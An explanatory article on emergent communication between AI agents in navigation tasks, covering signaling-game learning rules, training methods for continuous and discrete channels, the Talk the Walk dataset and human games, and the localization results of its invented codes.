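# Invented codes and human language between two agents that must navigate together

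## How two agents learn a code, and what it means to compare it with language

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which software agents, usually neural networks, invent their own signals while learning a task together. The signals have no set meaning at first, and the agents send them more or less at random. Training then strengthens whatever helped the agents succeed, until the signals carry information that both sides use. Researchers call the result an emergent code or emergent protocol.

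Navigation suits these experiments because the knowledge needed to find a route is easy to divide between two agents. One has the map and knows the destination, while the other is in the street and sees its surroundings. Two people in that position would talk, and two agents that have learned a human language can too. Researchers can therefore compare an invented code with human language on one task, as in Talk the Walk, an experiment with a guide and a tourist.

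### Why messages pay

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has a reason to communicate only if there are other agents and none of them sees the whole situation. In their set-up all agents also receive the same reward, so the map-holder gains when its partner arrives. Sending a message does not directly change the reward, so the message's value depends entirely on what the receiver does next.

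A code is hard to discover by trial and error because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. If the receiver gets it wrong, training discourages the sender from trying that message again. The number of possible codes is also enormous. For a riddle in which four prisoners communicate through a single light switch, Foerster and colleagues put the number of possible policies at 4 to the power 88,572.

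### Four directions, four symbols

In the smallest navigation problem of this kind, a guide knows which of four directions leads to the goal, and a walker who doesn't know must step north, east, south or west. The guide can send one of four symbols, 1 to 4, which mean nothing at first. If the walker steps the right way, both score a point. The philosopher David Lewis described games of this form in 1969. Barrett (2006) simulated the four-way version in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, using a learning rule simple enough to follow by hand.

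The guide has four urns, one per direction, each starting with one ball for every symbol. The walker has four urns, one per symbol, each starting with one ball for every direction. In each round, the guide draws a ball from the urn for the true direction and sends the symbol on it. The walker then draws a ball from the urn for that symbol and steps in the direction on the ball. Both players put their balls back in the urns they came from, and after a success each also adds another ball of the same kind.

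Suppose the first success comes when the goal lies north, the guide happens to send 3 and the walker goes north. The guide will now send 3 for north two times in five instead of one in four, and the walker will go north on a 3 two times in five. The pair's chance of getting north right rises from 0.25 to 0.31. Its chance of getting each other direction right drops slightly, to about 0.24, because the walker is now less likely to go any other way on a 3. Over many rounds, this chance pairing of 3 with north becomes a convention.

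The two agents don't always settle on a good code. In Barrett's simulations, 21.9% of the four-way runs stalled at about three successes in four. Pure chance would give one in four, so even these pairs had learned something. In a stalled run, two directions typically share a symbol while another direction uses two, and neither player can improve by changing alone. When Barrett also removed a ball after every failure, fewer than 1% of runs stalled.

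### Training a continuous channel

Neural networks replace the urns with adjustable weights. They learn by gradients: a procedure compares the network's output with what would have been better, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and nudges every weight accordingly. If the guide sends a continuous message, meaning a list of real numbers, nothing stops this backward pass at the border between the two agents. It goes like this:

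1. The guide's network reads the map and puts out some numbers.
2. The walker's network takes those numbers in, along with its own view, and chooses a step.
3. The walker's error travels back through the walker's weights to its inputs. For each number in the message, this shows whether a higher or a lower value would have reduced the error.
4. The same correction continues into the guide's weights.

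So the guide's network learns how its message should have differed, not just whether the pair won. Foerster and colleagues call their version DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning). During training, the guide sends real numbers, and the channel adds random noise to each one and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the channel sends a single bit instead, which is 1 if the raw number is above zero and 0 otherwise. The noise scrambles middling values, which pushes the guide's numbers towards the extremes, so rounding them later loses little. Two bits can name four directions.

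In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to identify the other's digit by exchanging one bit per step. DIAL reached the best possible score, while the same architecture trained on reward alone, called RIAL, failed to learn at all. The paper explains the difference with a simpler game, in which the payoff depends on whether the sum of the two agents' private numbers and the receiver's move is odd or even. Until the agents have a code, every message in that game earns zero on average, so the reward doesn't help the sender choose between messages. DIAL's gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did, and it does not cancel out.

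In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) observe that a continuous channel turns two agents into a single large network, with the message as one of its layers. Training can therefore trace the listener's errors back through the listener to the speaker. This matters for any comparison with speech, because a human speaker has no such access to a listener's brain.

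### Training discrete symbols

Backpropagation does not work directly through a discrete message, which is one symbol out of a fixed set. A tiny change in the guide's weights either leaves the choice of symbol unchanged or flips it, so there is no useful gradient. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) distinguishes "reinforced" methods, which learn messages from feedback such as reward, from "differentiable" methods, which find a way to pass gradients from receiver to sender anyway. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) give the standard method for each in *EGG*, a software toolkit for communication games.

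The reward-based recipe is a policy-gradient method with the name REINFORCE. The guide's network assigns a probability to each symbol and draws one at random. The walker does likewise with its steps. After the round, the guide's weights move in the direction

(R − b) × ∇ log p(m)

where R is the reward, b is the running average of past rewards, and p(m) is the probability that the guide gave to the symbol it sent. Early in the four-direction game b is about 0.25. If the guide sends 3 and the walker steps the right way, the factor is +0.75 and symbol 3 becomes clearly more likely for that direction; after a miss it is −0.25 and the symbol becomes slightly less likely. This works even when the score is a bare hit or miss. It is noisy, though, since the credit that a symbol gets depends on what the walker happened to do, and the walker's habits are shifting at the same time.

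The Gumbel-softmax recipe replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training. The guide sends a blend of all the symbols, in which symbol i has the weight

y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Here p_i is the symbol's probability, g_i is fresh random noise, and τ is a "temperature". At a low temperature, one weight is near 1 and the rest are near 0, so the blend is almost a pure symbol but still has a slope. A common variant, the straight-through estimator, sends the pure symbol in the forward pass and uses the blend only in the backward pass. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) used this variant to train agents that send strings of symbols.

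Almost all the studies that Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) review in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* use REINFORCE or straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The review finds neither clearly better at producing language-like codes. Gumbel-softmax seems to produce them faster, but it again raises the objection that the two agents are effectively one large network.

### Two training runs, two codes

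A perfect code for the four-direction game gives each direction its own symbol. With four symbols, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes, and all of them score the same. For n directions and n symbols the count is n!, as LaCroix (2019) notes in *The Correction Game*. Which code a pair learns depends on chance early in training. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) state the general principle that a training process that can produce one optimal policy is equally likely to produce any equivalent one.

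Now take the guide from one successful run and the walker from another. Fix the guide's code, and the walker's may be any of the 24:

| Directions the walker gets right | Number of the 24 possible pairings |
| --- | --- |
| all four | 1 |
| three | 0 |
| two | 6 |
| one | 8 |
| none | 9 |

On average, the walker gets one direction in four right, the same as if it ignored the guide and guessed. But in nine of the 24 pairings, a walker that trusts an unfamiliar guide's symbols never steps the right way, however long the two keep going, whereas a walker that guessed sometimes would.

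Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play tests them with partners from other training runs. The 24-way tie assumes that nothing in the set-up favours one assignment of symbols to directions over another. Bullard and colleagues show how such a tie can break in a game where a robot signals by moving, longer moves use more energy, and some messages are much more common than others. The best code uses the lowest-energy moves for the most common messages, and separately trained agents can in principle all arrive at it. The tie remains when the four directions are equally frequent and the four symbols take no energy to send.

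### When a signal means something

Grounding is the link between a signal and the thing, place or action it stands for. In the four-direction game, symbol 3 is grounded in "north" for a pair if the guide sends it when the goal lies north and the walker then goes north. With richer inputs, the link can differ from what an observer would expect. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni in which two agents learned to signal which of two photographs was the target. The photographs showed objects from about 500 categories, but the trained agents did nearly as well on images of random noise. They were probably signalling how the two pictures compared in shallow visual properties, with nothing like a word for "dog".

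Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split the question of whether agents are communicating into two parts. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message changes the receiver's behaviour, compared with an empty message. Their experiment shows that positive signalling can arise without positive listening, even though there seems to be no point in signalling to a receiver that ignores the messages.

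Researchers had pairs of agents play simple payoff games, with the payoffs redrawn every round and a chance to exchange messages before moving. The messages looked meaningful because an agent's symbol predicted its own next action. The researchers then repeated the training with every message swapped for a random one before it reached the other agent, so that communication was impossible. The link between symbol and action was just as strong (0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest game, on a measure where zero means no link). It arose because the same layers of the network produced both the action and the message, and it almost disappeared when separate networks produced them. In the games where the real messages were delivered, changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent's move in 89% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

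These agents had partly conflicting interests, and each could see both payoff tables, so the messages gave them little new information. A walker who knows nothing without the guide can't beat chance unless it listens. But in most navigation tasks the walker has its own view and can get somewhere without help, so beating chance doesn't show that it listens. Cutting the channel after training doesn't settle this, because a network may fail on any unfamiliar input, including silence. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message, for example by replacing the guide's 3 with a 1, and checking whether the walker's choice changes.

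### Success, reading and transfer

People often confuse three questions about a code: whether the two agents succeed, whether a person can read the code, and whether it still works in conditions the agents were not trained for.

Task success is the share of episodes in which the pair reaches the goal, preferably reported with the number of steps taken. Interpretability is how well a person can both say what a message means and send one that has the intended effect. A common tool for reading messages is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact about the situation from the message, or the message from the fact. A successful probe shows that the message contains the information, but not that the receiver uses it.

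A code may transfer to a new partner, a new task, or a human user, and each kind of transfer needs its own test. Symbols for the four compass directions would still work in another city, but symbols for particular street corners would not. A person taking notes could work out the four-direction code from a few dozen rounds and then steer the walker, but a guide from another training run does no better than chance with that walker, even though the original pair succeeds every time.

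Larger codes are harder to read. Lazaridou and Baroni compare interpreting them to linguistic fieldwork with "an alien race", because nobody knows where one word ends and the next begins, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning from one context to another. Some codes are easier to interpret, such as that of Havrylov and Titov's agents, who sent 5261 2250 5211 for pizza, where the first number marked food and the second baked food. But Kottur and colleagues got one symbol per attribute only after they cut the vocabulary sharply and removed one agent's memory.

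Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, argues that researchers have mostly tested codes on new inputs or for language-like structure, and that success with new partners is a distinct property which symbolic codes often lack. Human users are the hardest new partners and, in a sense, the purpose of the research. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), who survey 181 publications in *Emergent Language*, count communication with people among the field's fundamental goals. They warn that encouraging agents to communicate does not by itself produce anything like natural language.

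### What ordinary language adds

A guide that uses English doesn't settle on one of the 24 codes by chance, because "north" had its meaning before the task began and every walker trained on English shares it. This solves the problem of working with an unfamiliar partner more than it solves grounding, since the walker still has to connect "the bank on the corner" with the pixels in front of it.

People can also use language to ask each other questions. Much of the work on emergent codes uses a single message in one direction, and the first version of EGG supports only that. This restriction comes from the games, and agents can also take turns with an invented code. Lazaridou and Baroni report a guessing game in which agents exchanged more messages when the round was harder.

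Repair means noticing a misunderstanding and fixing it. In LaCroix's minimal model, when the receiver does the wrong thing, the sender can signal "wrong", and the receiver then tries one of the remaining actions. If the guide and walker from separate runs do this after every miss, the walker finds the right direction in two and a half attempts on average and four at most. Repair therefore lets a pair that would otherwise fail succeed, though slowly. But the two must already share the signal for "wrong", and LaCroix's model assumes that they learned it earlier, in another game. Speakers of a common language have such a signal from the start.

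Bailey and colleagues argue that agents that invent a code to solve a shared task may be a better prospect for safe and interpretable systems than language models. Their reason is that language models learn first of all to produce likely text, whereas these agents are under pressure to be informative and truthful. Two points seem to weaken this argument. The pressure is to inform the partner, which doesn't help a person listening in who has no way to read the code. Developers also now train language models by reward on tasks with checkable answers, as the review mentions.

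The evidence for invented codes also comes from small experiments. Most of the sending agents in the review have fewer than about six million parameters, and only three of the 34 main studies it lists put the agents in an interactive environment, where they do more than pass messages about an object.

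## Talk the Walk: the navigation task and how people solved it by chat

Talk the Walk is a game for two players, one of whom sees the streets while the other sees only a map. In *Talk the Walk*, De Vries, Shuster and colleagues (2018) had people play it by typing to each other in English, and neural networks play it either in English or in a code of their own. The human games provided the score for the agents to beat and the English that the language-using agents learned from.

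### The streets, the map and the rules

The team used a 360-degree camera to photograph parts of five New York neighbourhoods: Hell's Kitchen, the East Village, the Financial District and the Upper East Side in Manhattan, and Williamsburg in Brooklyn. They picked areas with a regular street plan, roughly five intersections by five, and took a picture at all four corners of each intersection, which gave each neighbourhood a grid of about ten corners by ten. Facebook, where most of the team worked, said they chose real streets and unscripted chat to make the task harder and its results more relevant, since simulated streets are tidier than real ones.

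Each game uses a block and the four intersections around it, which makes a 4×4 grid of 16 corners. The computer picks a starting corner, a direction to face and a target corner at random. The tourist sees the view from the current corner and can turn left, turn right or go forward to the next corner, which may be across the street or a block away. A tourist who tries to leave the grid gets a warning and stays put. The guide sees the 16 corners from above and knows which one is the target, but can't see the tourist.

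The guide and tourist can type to each other at any time. When the guide thinks the tourist has arrived, they ask the system to check. The game ends after a correct check or a third wrong one. De Vries and colleagues allowed three attempts because people often ended up at the wrong corner of the right intersection. Guessing three different corners at random would find the target in 3 out of 16 games, so the chance level is 18.75%. The team also tried larger grids, but most players found them too difficult.

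The guide's map shows any landmarks at each corner, but no pictures or street names. The researchers labelled the landmarks by hand as one of nine kinds: bar, bank, shop, coffee shop, theatre, playing field, hotel, subway station or restaurant. They recorded 307 landmarks, mostly shops and restaurants, for roughly 500 corners. Some corners have several landmarks and others have none.

### Why the pair has to talk both ways

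Street names would have made the game too easy. Two names identify an intersection, so a tourist who could read the signs could give their location in one message, and the guide could reply with a list of moves. But a tourist who reports a bank could be at any bank on the map. De Vries and colleagues kept the landmark categories coarse so that no single landmark would give away the tourist's position. They calculated that even a perfect guesser who knew everything on the tourist's corner would pick the right corner only about 35% of the time.

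The guide and the tourist both have to share information, whichever way they approach the task. To give directions, the guide first has to find out where the tourist is, and can't see what the tourist sees after each move. The guide can instead describe the target and let the tourist look for it, but then the tourist has to report back on what they found.

Later dialogues show how walkers' questions differ when the guide already knows their position. Han, Min and colleagues (2025), in *DialNav*, collected 2,231 navigation games inside photographed houses, in which the guide had to work out where the walker was. They compared these with an older collection, CVDN, in which the guide knows the walker's exact position. The places and goals largely match, because 1,401 of the DialNav tasks came from CVDN. Questions in DialNav averaged about 28 words, and in a sample of 100 games, walkers described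 their surroundings in 97% of first exchanges. The example they give of a CVDN question is just "Should I exit this room?" Han and colleagues call Talk the Walk the closest earlier work, though a highly constrained one.

### How well people did

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The researchers paired them at random and had them alternate between the two roles. More than 600 workers successfully completed at least one game. Pairs reached the target 10,310 times and failed 3,124 times, a success rate of 76.74%.

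| Neighbourhood | Reached the target | Failed | Disconnected | Success rate without disconnections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hell's Kitchen | 2,075 | 762 | 867 | 73.1% |
| Williamsburg | 2,077 | 683 | 780 | 75.3% |
| East Village | 2,035 | 713 | 624 | 74.1% |
| Financial District | 2,042 | 607 | 497 | 77.1% |
| Upper East Side | 2,081 | 359 | 576 | 85.3% |

The headline success rate leaves out 3,344 games that ended when a player disconnected. Counting them all as failures would lower it to about 61%. That is probably too low, because connections drop for many reasons, but some of these players may have quit because they were lost. Pairs did clearly better on the Upper East Side than anywhere else under the same rules, perhaps because its landmarks are easier to tell apart.

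A tourist can stumble on the target or recognise it from a description, so a success doesn't prove that the guide knew where the tourist was. *Where Are You*, by Batra, Parikh and colleagues, separately tested how well people could locate a partner inside a building. One player asked questions and gave instructions to find the other on a detailed map, and got within three metres in 70.4% of cases.

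In successful Talk the Walk games, the tourist made more than 44 actions and sent about 8 messages on average, while the guide sent about 9. Together, the players used a vocabulary of more than 10,000 words, although the map had only nine kinds of landmark.

The paper's results table gives a much smaller number for the same people, 15.05 steps, probably because turning on the spot counts as an action but not as a step. The agents in that table move up, down, left or right and never turn, so a comparable human count would leave out the turns. The one game that de Vries and colleagues print in full fits this explanation, since 45 of the tourist's 64 actions are turns and 19 are moves forward.

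Even 15 steps is about six times as many as a tourist who knew the way would have needed, since two corners chosen at random from a 4×4 grid are 2.5 moves apart on average and never more than six. People presumably took most of their steps to find out where they were or to undo mistakes.

### One game from start to finish

The printed game has 39 messages, more than most. The guide first asks what the tourist is near, and the tourist reports a Brooks Brothers in front of them. The guide's map has no business names, so the guide asks whether that is a shop or a restaurant, and the tourist says it sells clothes. The guide then tells the tourist to go to the intersection in the northwest corner of the map, but the tourist has no map. The tourist replies that there seems to be a bank behind them.

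The guide settles on a position based on a shop and a bank, but it is the wrong one. The guide sends the tourist left and up the road to look for an intersection with shops on two corners. After some walking, the tourist reports Radio City Music Hall on the left, then says they can't go any further. The guide seems to work out the tourist's real position from the theatre, and asks them to turn until it is on their right and go straight. The tourist points out that this means going back the way they came. The guide agrees and explains, "I was looking at the wrong bank".

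They start again from the place they both know. The tourist promises to message the guide on getting back to Brooks Brothers and the bank, and the guide says to turn right when the bank is on the left. But the tourist runs into another dead end, and the guide has to ask whether they are on the same side of the street as before. When the guide finally asks for a check, the tourist is not at the target location.

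By now the tourist seems to be at the right intersection but on the wrong corner, which is the situation the extra attempts were meant for. The tourist asks what to look for, and the guide repeats that two corners should have shops and that the target is a corner without one. The tourist sees two shop corners and a bank corner, and the guide confirms this from the map. The tourist then asks whether to try the bank, a shop or the blank corner, which might be a hotel. The guide picks the hotel and warns that the map may show it slightly out of place. The tourist replies that this is possible because the hotel is big, and walks over. The game ends with the second check, which under the rules means that the pair succeeded.

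Only about half of the tourist's 19 messages report where the tourist is or what they see. In the others, the tourist answers questions, objects to an instruction, confirms a turn, makes a promise and asks what to do next. The guide asks questions, gives instructions, confirms things and admits a mistake, which lets the tourist know which earlier directions to forget.

Some players also made small talk. Facebook describes a tourist who came upon two coffee shops and a Chipotle close together and wrote that this was the place to go on a visit to New York. The guide replied "heaven!" Such messages don't help find the target, and Facebook's researchers thought this partly explained why agents did better with messages they generated themselves than with the players' messages.

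### The Map Task

Linguists had been studying this kind of conversation long before Talk the Walk. Brown, Anderson, Yule and Shillcock introduced the Map Task in 1983. It became well known through a collection of recordings that Anne Anderson and colleagues presented in *The HCRC map task corpus* (1991), named for the Human Communication Research Centre in Scotland. De Vries and colleagues cite the Map Task as a forerunner of their own task.

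HCRC describes a procedure in which two speakers sit opposite each other, each with a map the other can't see. The giver's map shows a route, which the follower has to draw on the other map. The maps deliberately differ, and the researchers tell the speakers this at the start but leave them to discover the differences. Sixty-four Glasgow undergraduates recorded 128 dialogues, half of them with a barrier that prevented eye contact. HCRC scores a pair by laying a grid of one-centimetre squares over the maps and counting the squares between the two routes, so pairs can succeed to different degrees, whereas a pair in Talk the Walk either reaches the target or doesn't.

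In *HCRC Dialogue Structure Coding Manual*, Carletta, Isard and colleagues sorted everything said in these recordings into a short list of moves, such as instructing, explaining, checking, querying, replying and acknowledging. The list fits the New York game well. By its definitions, the guide's question about Brooks Brothers is a query and the tourist's unprompted remark about the bank is an explanation. "Making the right at the bank" is an acknowledgement because it repeats the instruction in the tourist's own words.

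In the Map Task, both maps show the starting point, so the giver knows where the follower begins. In Talk the Walk, the giver doesn't know the starting point, and the follower has photographs instead of a map. The older design is still in use in *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), a collection of human games in which one landmark on the follower's map is in the wrong place.

The HCRC maps can cause the same kind of confusion that misled the guide in New York. Some landmarks appear twice on the giver's map and only once on the follower's, so a pair can agree to go to "the parked van" and mean two different vans. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) used the language model GPT-5 to label 13,077 mentions of landmarks with what the speaker meant and what the listener took it to mean. In 1.8% of all mentions, the speaker and listener understood the mention differently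 without noticing. The rate was 12.0% for the doubled landmarks and 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both maps.

These rates may be too low. When Li and colleagues checked 504 of the labels by hand, 94.4% were correct, but GPT-5 had access to both maps, which made confusion harder for it to detect. In one dialogue the giver mistook the finish for the start, and the model missed the resulting misunderstanding, which lasted nearly half the conversation. The rates also count single mentions, and one misunderstood mention is enough to send a follower the wrong way. Talk the Walk probably creates more chances for such misunderstandings than the Map Task does, because it has only nine kinds of landmark, mostly shops and restaurants, so duplicates are hard to avoid on a map of 16 corners.

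## The codes that the Talk the Walk agents invented

In the printed game, the guide picked the wrong bank and sent the tourist the wrong way. The guide had failed at what De Vries and colleagues call localization, which is working out where the tourist is from what the tourist says. They consider it arguably the most important part of the task, because a guide who can't place the tourist can't tell when the tourist has arrived. So they first trained networks on localization alone, then used them to play whole games.

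Researchers still study localization as a separate problem. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) improves localization by DialNav's guide, using a network originally designed for following navigation instructions. That guide reads English, whereas the Talk the Walk agents in this section started with no language.

### One walk, one message, one guess

The tourist starts at a random corner of a 4×4 map and makes T random moves, where T is between 0 and 3. It observes the landmarks at the starting corner and at each corner it reaches, then sends one message to the guide, which can't ask questions. The guide uses the message and the landmark map to guess which of the 16 corners the tourist is on. A random guess would be right 6.25% of the time, and since the guide can't see the streets, practically any accuracy above that has to come from the message.

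De Vries and colleagues made the tourist's job easier for the network than it was for people. Instead of a photograph, the tourist network gets a list of the landmarks at its corner, in the same nine categories as the guide's map, or a symbol for an empty corner. They call this "perfect perception". They had first tried to train classifiers to recognise the landmarks in the photographs, using standard image features and the text on shop signs. They scored the results with F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the landmarks and raises few false alarms. The best classifier scored 0.32 on photographs outside its training set, which is no better than random guessing and below the 0.39 scored by assuming that every kind of landmark is always present. It had scored 0.61 on its training photographs, so it had probably memorised many of them, which is easy with only 307 landmarks in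 the whole collection.

Machine vision has improved a great deal since 2018. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that accept images could navigate New York routes averaging 1.8 km, using only street photographs taken at intersections. GPT-5 reached the destination 54% of the time, and 94% of the time when the researchers gave it memory aids and had it write down the destination's address, its own estimated position and walking directions. With the same help, it reached the destination 30% of the time in Tokyo. These models can read street signs and have learned a lot about New York from their training text, so the result doesn't measure how well they would label a corner as "bank" or "shop". Still, the 2018 team's reason for replacing photographs with labels looks much weaker now.

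De Vries and colleagues also ignored which way the tourist is facing. The tourist moves up, down, left or right on the map instead of turning and walking forward, as if it had a compass. But it gets only the landmarks at its own corner, whereas a person could also look across the street.

### From landmarks to a message

Suppose the tourist sees a restaurant, moves right and sees a bank. It builds a message in four steps:

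1. It looks up a list of 500 numbers for each landmark it saw. Training sets these numbers, which mean nothing at first. If a corner has several landmarks, it adds their lists together.
2. It multiplies the list for each corner, number by number, by a "gate" that belongs to that point in the walk. A gate is another list of 500 learned numbers, all between 0 and 1.
3. It adds up the gated lists. The total is the observation half of the message.
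4. It does the same with its moves, using separate lists for left, right, up and down. The total is the action half.

In symbols, the observation half is

m_obs = Σ_t σ(g_t) ⊙ o_t

where o_t is the summed list for the corner at step t, g_t holds the learned numbers behind the gate, σ squeezes each of them into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number.

The gates are there to preserve order, because without them "restaurant, then bank" and "bank, then restaurant" would add up to the same total. The gate for the starting corner could, for example, let through mainly the first 250 numbers and the gate for the next corner mainly the last 250, so that the guide could tell the two sequences apart.

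In the continuous version, the tourist sends these totals as they are, so the guide's error can be backpropagated to the tourist's weights. In the discrete version, the tourist applies σ once more to turn each total into a probability, then draws a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. A total of 2 gives a 1 about 88% of the time, and a total of 0 gives a 1 half the time.

Gradients cannot pass through randomly drawn digits, so the discrete tourist learns by REINFORCE, a reward-based method. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the guide gave to the correct corner, so the reward is −0.69 when that probability is 50% and −0.11 when it is 90%. (The paper's formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward bad messages, so the reward here follows the paper's description in words, "the negative guide's loss".) The baseline b is a prediction of the reward from the tourist's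 own totals; simpler methods use a running average instead. The guide learns by ordinary gradients in both versions, because nothing random happens after the message arrives.

### How the guide shifts the map

The tourist's message describes several corners, but each corner on the guide's map lists only its own landmarks. To compare the two, the guide has to know which landmarks the tourist would have passed on the way to each corner. De Vries and colleagues built a mechanism for this called Masked Attention for Spatial Convolutions (MASC).

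A small invented map shows the idea:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | shop | restaurant | bank | shop |
| B | bank | restaurant | shop | empty |
| C | restaurant | shop | empty | bank |
| D | empty | bank | shop | restaurant |

If the tourist reports only a bank, there are four candidates (A3, B1, C4 and D2) and the guide has a one in four chance of guessing correctly. If the tourist reports a restaurant and then a bank, but not how it moved, the guide can rule out D2, since no restaurant is next to it. One move leads from a restaurant to A3, one to C4 and two to B1, so the best guess is B1, which is right half the time. If the tourist reports "restaurant, moved right, bank", only A3 is left.

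The guide can find A3 by sliding a copy of the map one step to the right. Each corner of the copy then shows what was on the corner to its left, so the restaurants land on A3, B3 and C2, and the one at D4 slides off the edge. Of those three corners, only A3 has a bank on the original map.

The network does this with vectors in place of words. The guide's map is a 4×4 grid U, with a learned list of numbers for every corner. For each move, the guide extracts a list a_t from the action half of the message and turns it into nine weights that add up to 1, arranged in a 3×3 square:

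Φ_t = softmax(W_act a_t + b_act)

The square works as a mask on a convolution, an operation that computes a new value for each corner from that corner and its eight neighbours. The guide multiplies a learned set of convolution weights W by the mask and applies the result to the map:

W_t = Φ_t ⊙ W

U_{t+1} = U_t ∗ W_t

If nearly all of the mask's weight is on the left-hand neighbour, every corner takes on what was to its left and the map slides right. If the weight is in the centre, the map stays put. The guide repeats this once per move, which gives T + 1 copies of the map, and combines them with gates of its own into a single list u(x,y) for each corner. It then scores each corner by how well that list matches the observation half of the message, e:

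s(x,y) = e · u(x,y)

A softmax turns the 16 scores into probabilities. If each matching landmark in the example is worth one point, A3 scores 2, five corners score 1 and the other ten score 0, which gives A3 a probability of 24%. If training makes each match worth five points, the probability rises to 97%.

### How often the guide was right

De Vries and colleagues tested the pairs on maps whose four intersections had not appeared in training. They also calculated an upper bound on accuracy for each condition, since some corners would produce the same report and a guide can do no better than pick the most likely of them.

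| Moves | Guide uses the moves (MASC) | Continuous | Discrete | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no moves to use | 32.29% | 33.12% | 35.00% |
| 1 | no | 35.16% | 39.53% | 51.72% |
| 1 | yes | 56.09% | 55.78% | 72.97% |
| 2 | no | 35.08% | 41.41% | 57.15% |
| 2 | yes | 66.80% | 62.15% | 86.64% |
| 3 | no | 33.11% | 43.51% | 55.84% |
| 3 | yes | 69.85% | 69.51% | 92.41% |

With no moves, both codes fall 2 or 3 points short of the bound, so the agents had learned to name the landmarks at one corner almost as well as possible. Longer walks help a guide that uses the moves, but the gap to the bound grows to about 23 points with three moves.

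If the guide receives observations but not moves, the bound on its accuracy stays below about 57% however long the walk is, for the same reason that B1 beat A3 in the example. The guides without MASC score well below that. The continuous pair stays at 32% to 35% whether the walk has no moves or three, so it gains almost nothing from the extra corners. This is partly because it memorises its training maps. With three moves, it scored 43.48% on those maps and 33.11% on new ones. With MASC, the score fell only from 71.32% to 69.85%, although the new maps were also slightly easier in principle.

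De Vries and colleagues credit MASC with these gains, and Facebook's researchers write in a blog post that it made localization more than twice as accurate in some cases. That is true of the continuous code with three moves (69.85% against 33.11%), but for the discrete code the factor is 1.6. A guide without MASC applies the same convolution whatever the tourist did, so it lacks both the shifting mechanism and the information about the moves. A third guide that received the moves but had to learn how to use them would have separated the two effects, but the results include no such guide. The bounds suggest that the information accounts for a good part of the gain. A guide without the moves can't exceed 55.84% on three-move walks, so at least 14 of the 26 points that the discrete code gained required information about the moves.

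### What the masks reveal about the moves

The masks partly reveal the code, because one can check whether the mask for "right" shifts the map right. De Vries and colleagues plotted the masks on three-move walks for a trained pair of agents that used discrete messages. The guide always decoded the first move correctly but sometimes mixed up the second and third. In one of their two examples, it decoded the first two moves correctly and the third as standing still. In the other, it decoded the tourist's second move as the third.

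These mistakes must lower accuracy, because one wrong shift misplaces every earlier landmark. The equations suggest another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the tourist on the invented map starts at the restaurant at A2, moves right to the bank at A3 and then down to the shop at B3. If the guide slides the map right and then down, the final copy correctly has the restaurant at B3. But the intermediate copy, which has only slid right, has the landmarks of B2 there, a corner the tourist never visited. To place the bank at B3, the guide would have to slide the map down first. It could learn to apply the moves in reverse order, since it has a separate decoding layer for each step, but the plots show that it applies the first move first. This may be one reason why a third move improved the continuous code by only three points while the bound rose by almost six.

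The masks also show only how the guide uses the action half of the message. An observer can't learn from them which digits stand for "right", or how the tourist would have to set those digits to send the guide somewhere else.

### How much of the code was invented

The designers settled much of what the agents would talk about before training began, although the term "emergent code" suggests that the agents worked this out for themselves. Half of the message is for observations and half is for moves. Both agents have access to the number of moves, and each has gates to keep track of their order. The guide shifts its map exactly once per move, within a 3×3 square, so a mask can represent little except a move to a neighbouring corner. Perfect perception also gives both agents the same nine categories, so the tourist never has to decide whether a building with tables in the window counts as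 a restaurant.

Training only had to choose the numbers. The tourist and the guide have separate tables for the landmarks, and these had to come to match. The agents also had to agree on which pattern stands for which move, since the guide was not told in advance that a particular pattern should slide the map left. These conventions are arbitrary, like using symbol 3 for north, so a tourist from one training run would presumably fail with a guide from another. The designers largely determined the grammar, and the agents learned a vocabulary for it.

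Building in the division between seeing and moving is a reasonable way to make a system that works, but it means the results can't show whether agents would have come up with that division on their own. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) split the evidence among several senders, each with its own message to the same receiver. With four senders, all 80 training runs produced a code in which separate parts of the message stood for separate properties, compared with 54% of runs with two senders. When the two senders were given longer messages, only 7 of 20 runs produced such a code. This suggests that how designers divide up a channel can shape the code more than the channel's size does.

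### A thousand digits to find one corner

De Vries and colleagues don't state the length of a discrete message, but their equations and embedding size imply 1,000 binary digits, 500 for the observations and 500 for the moves. Picking one corner out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 binary digits. These calculations and those in the next two paragraphs are not in their paper.

Four binary digits is too strict a standard, because the tourist has no map and doesn't know which corner it is on. It can only pass on what it saw and did, but a complete record of that takes at most 42 digits. Each move is one of four, which takes 2 digits, so three moves take 6. Each corner has some combination of nine kinds of landmark, which takes at most 9 digits if repeats at a corner don't count, so four corners take at most 36. The discrete message is about 24 times as long as the whole record. The continuous message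 is longer still, at 1,000 real numbers, or 32,000 binary digits at the usual computer precision.

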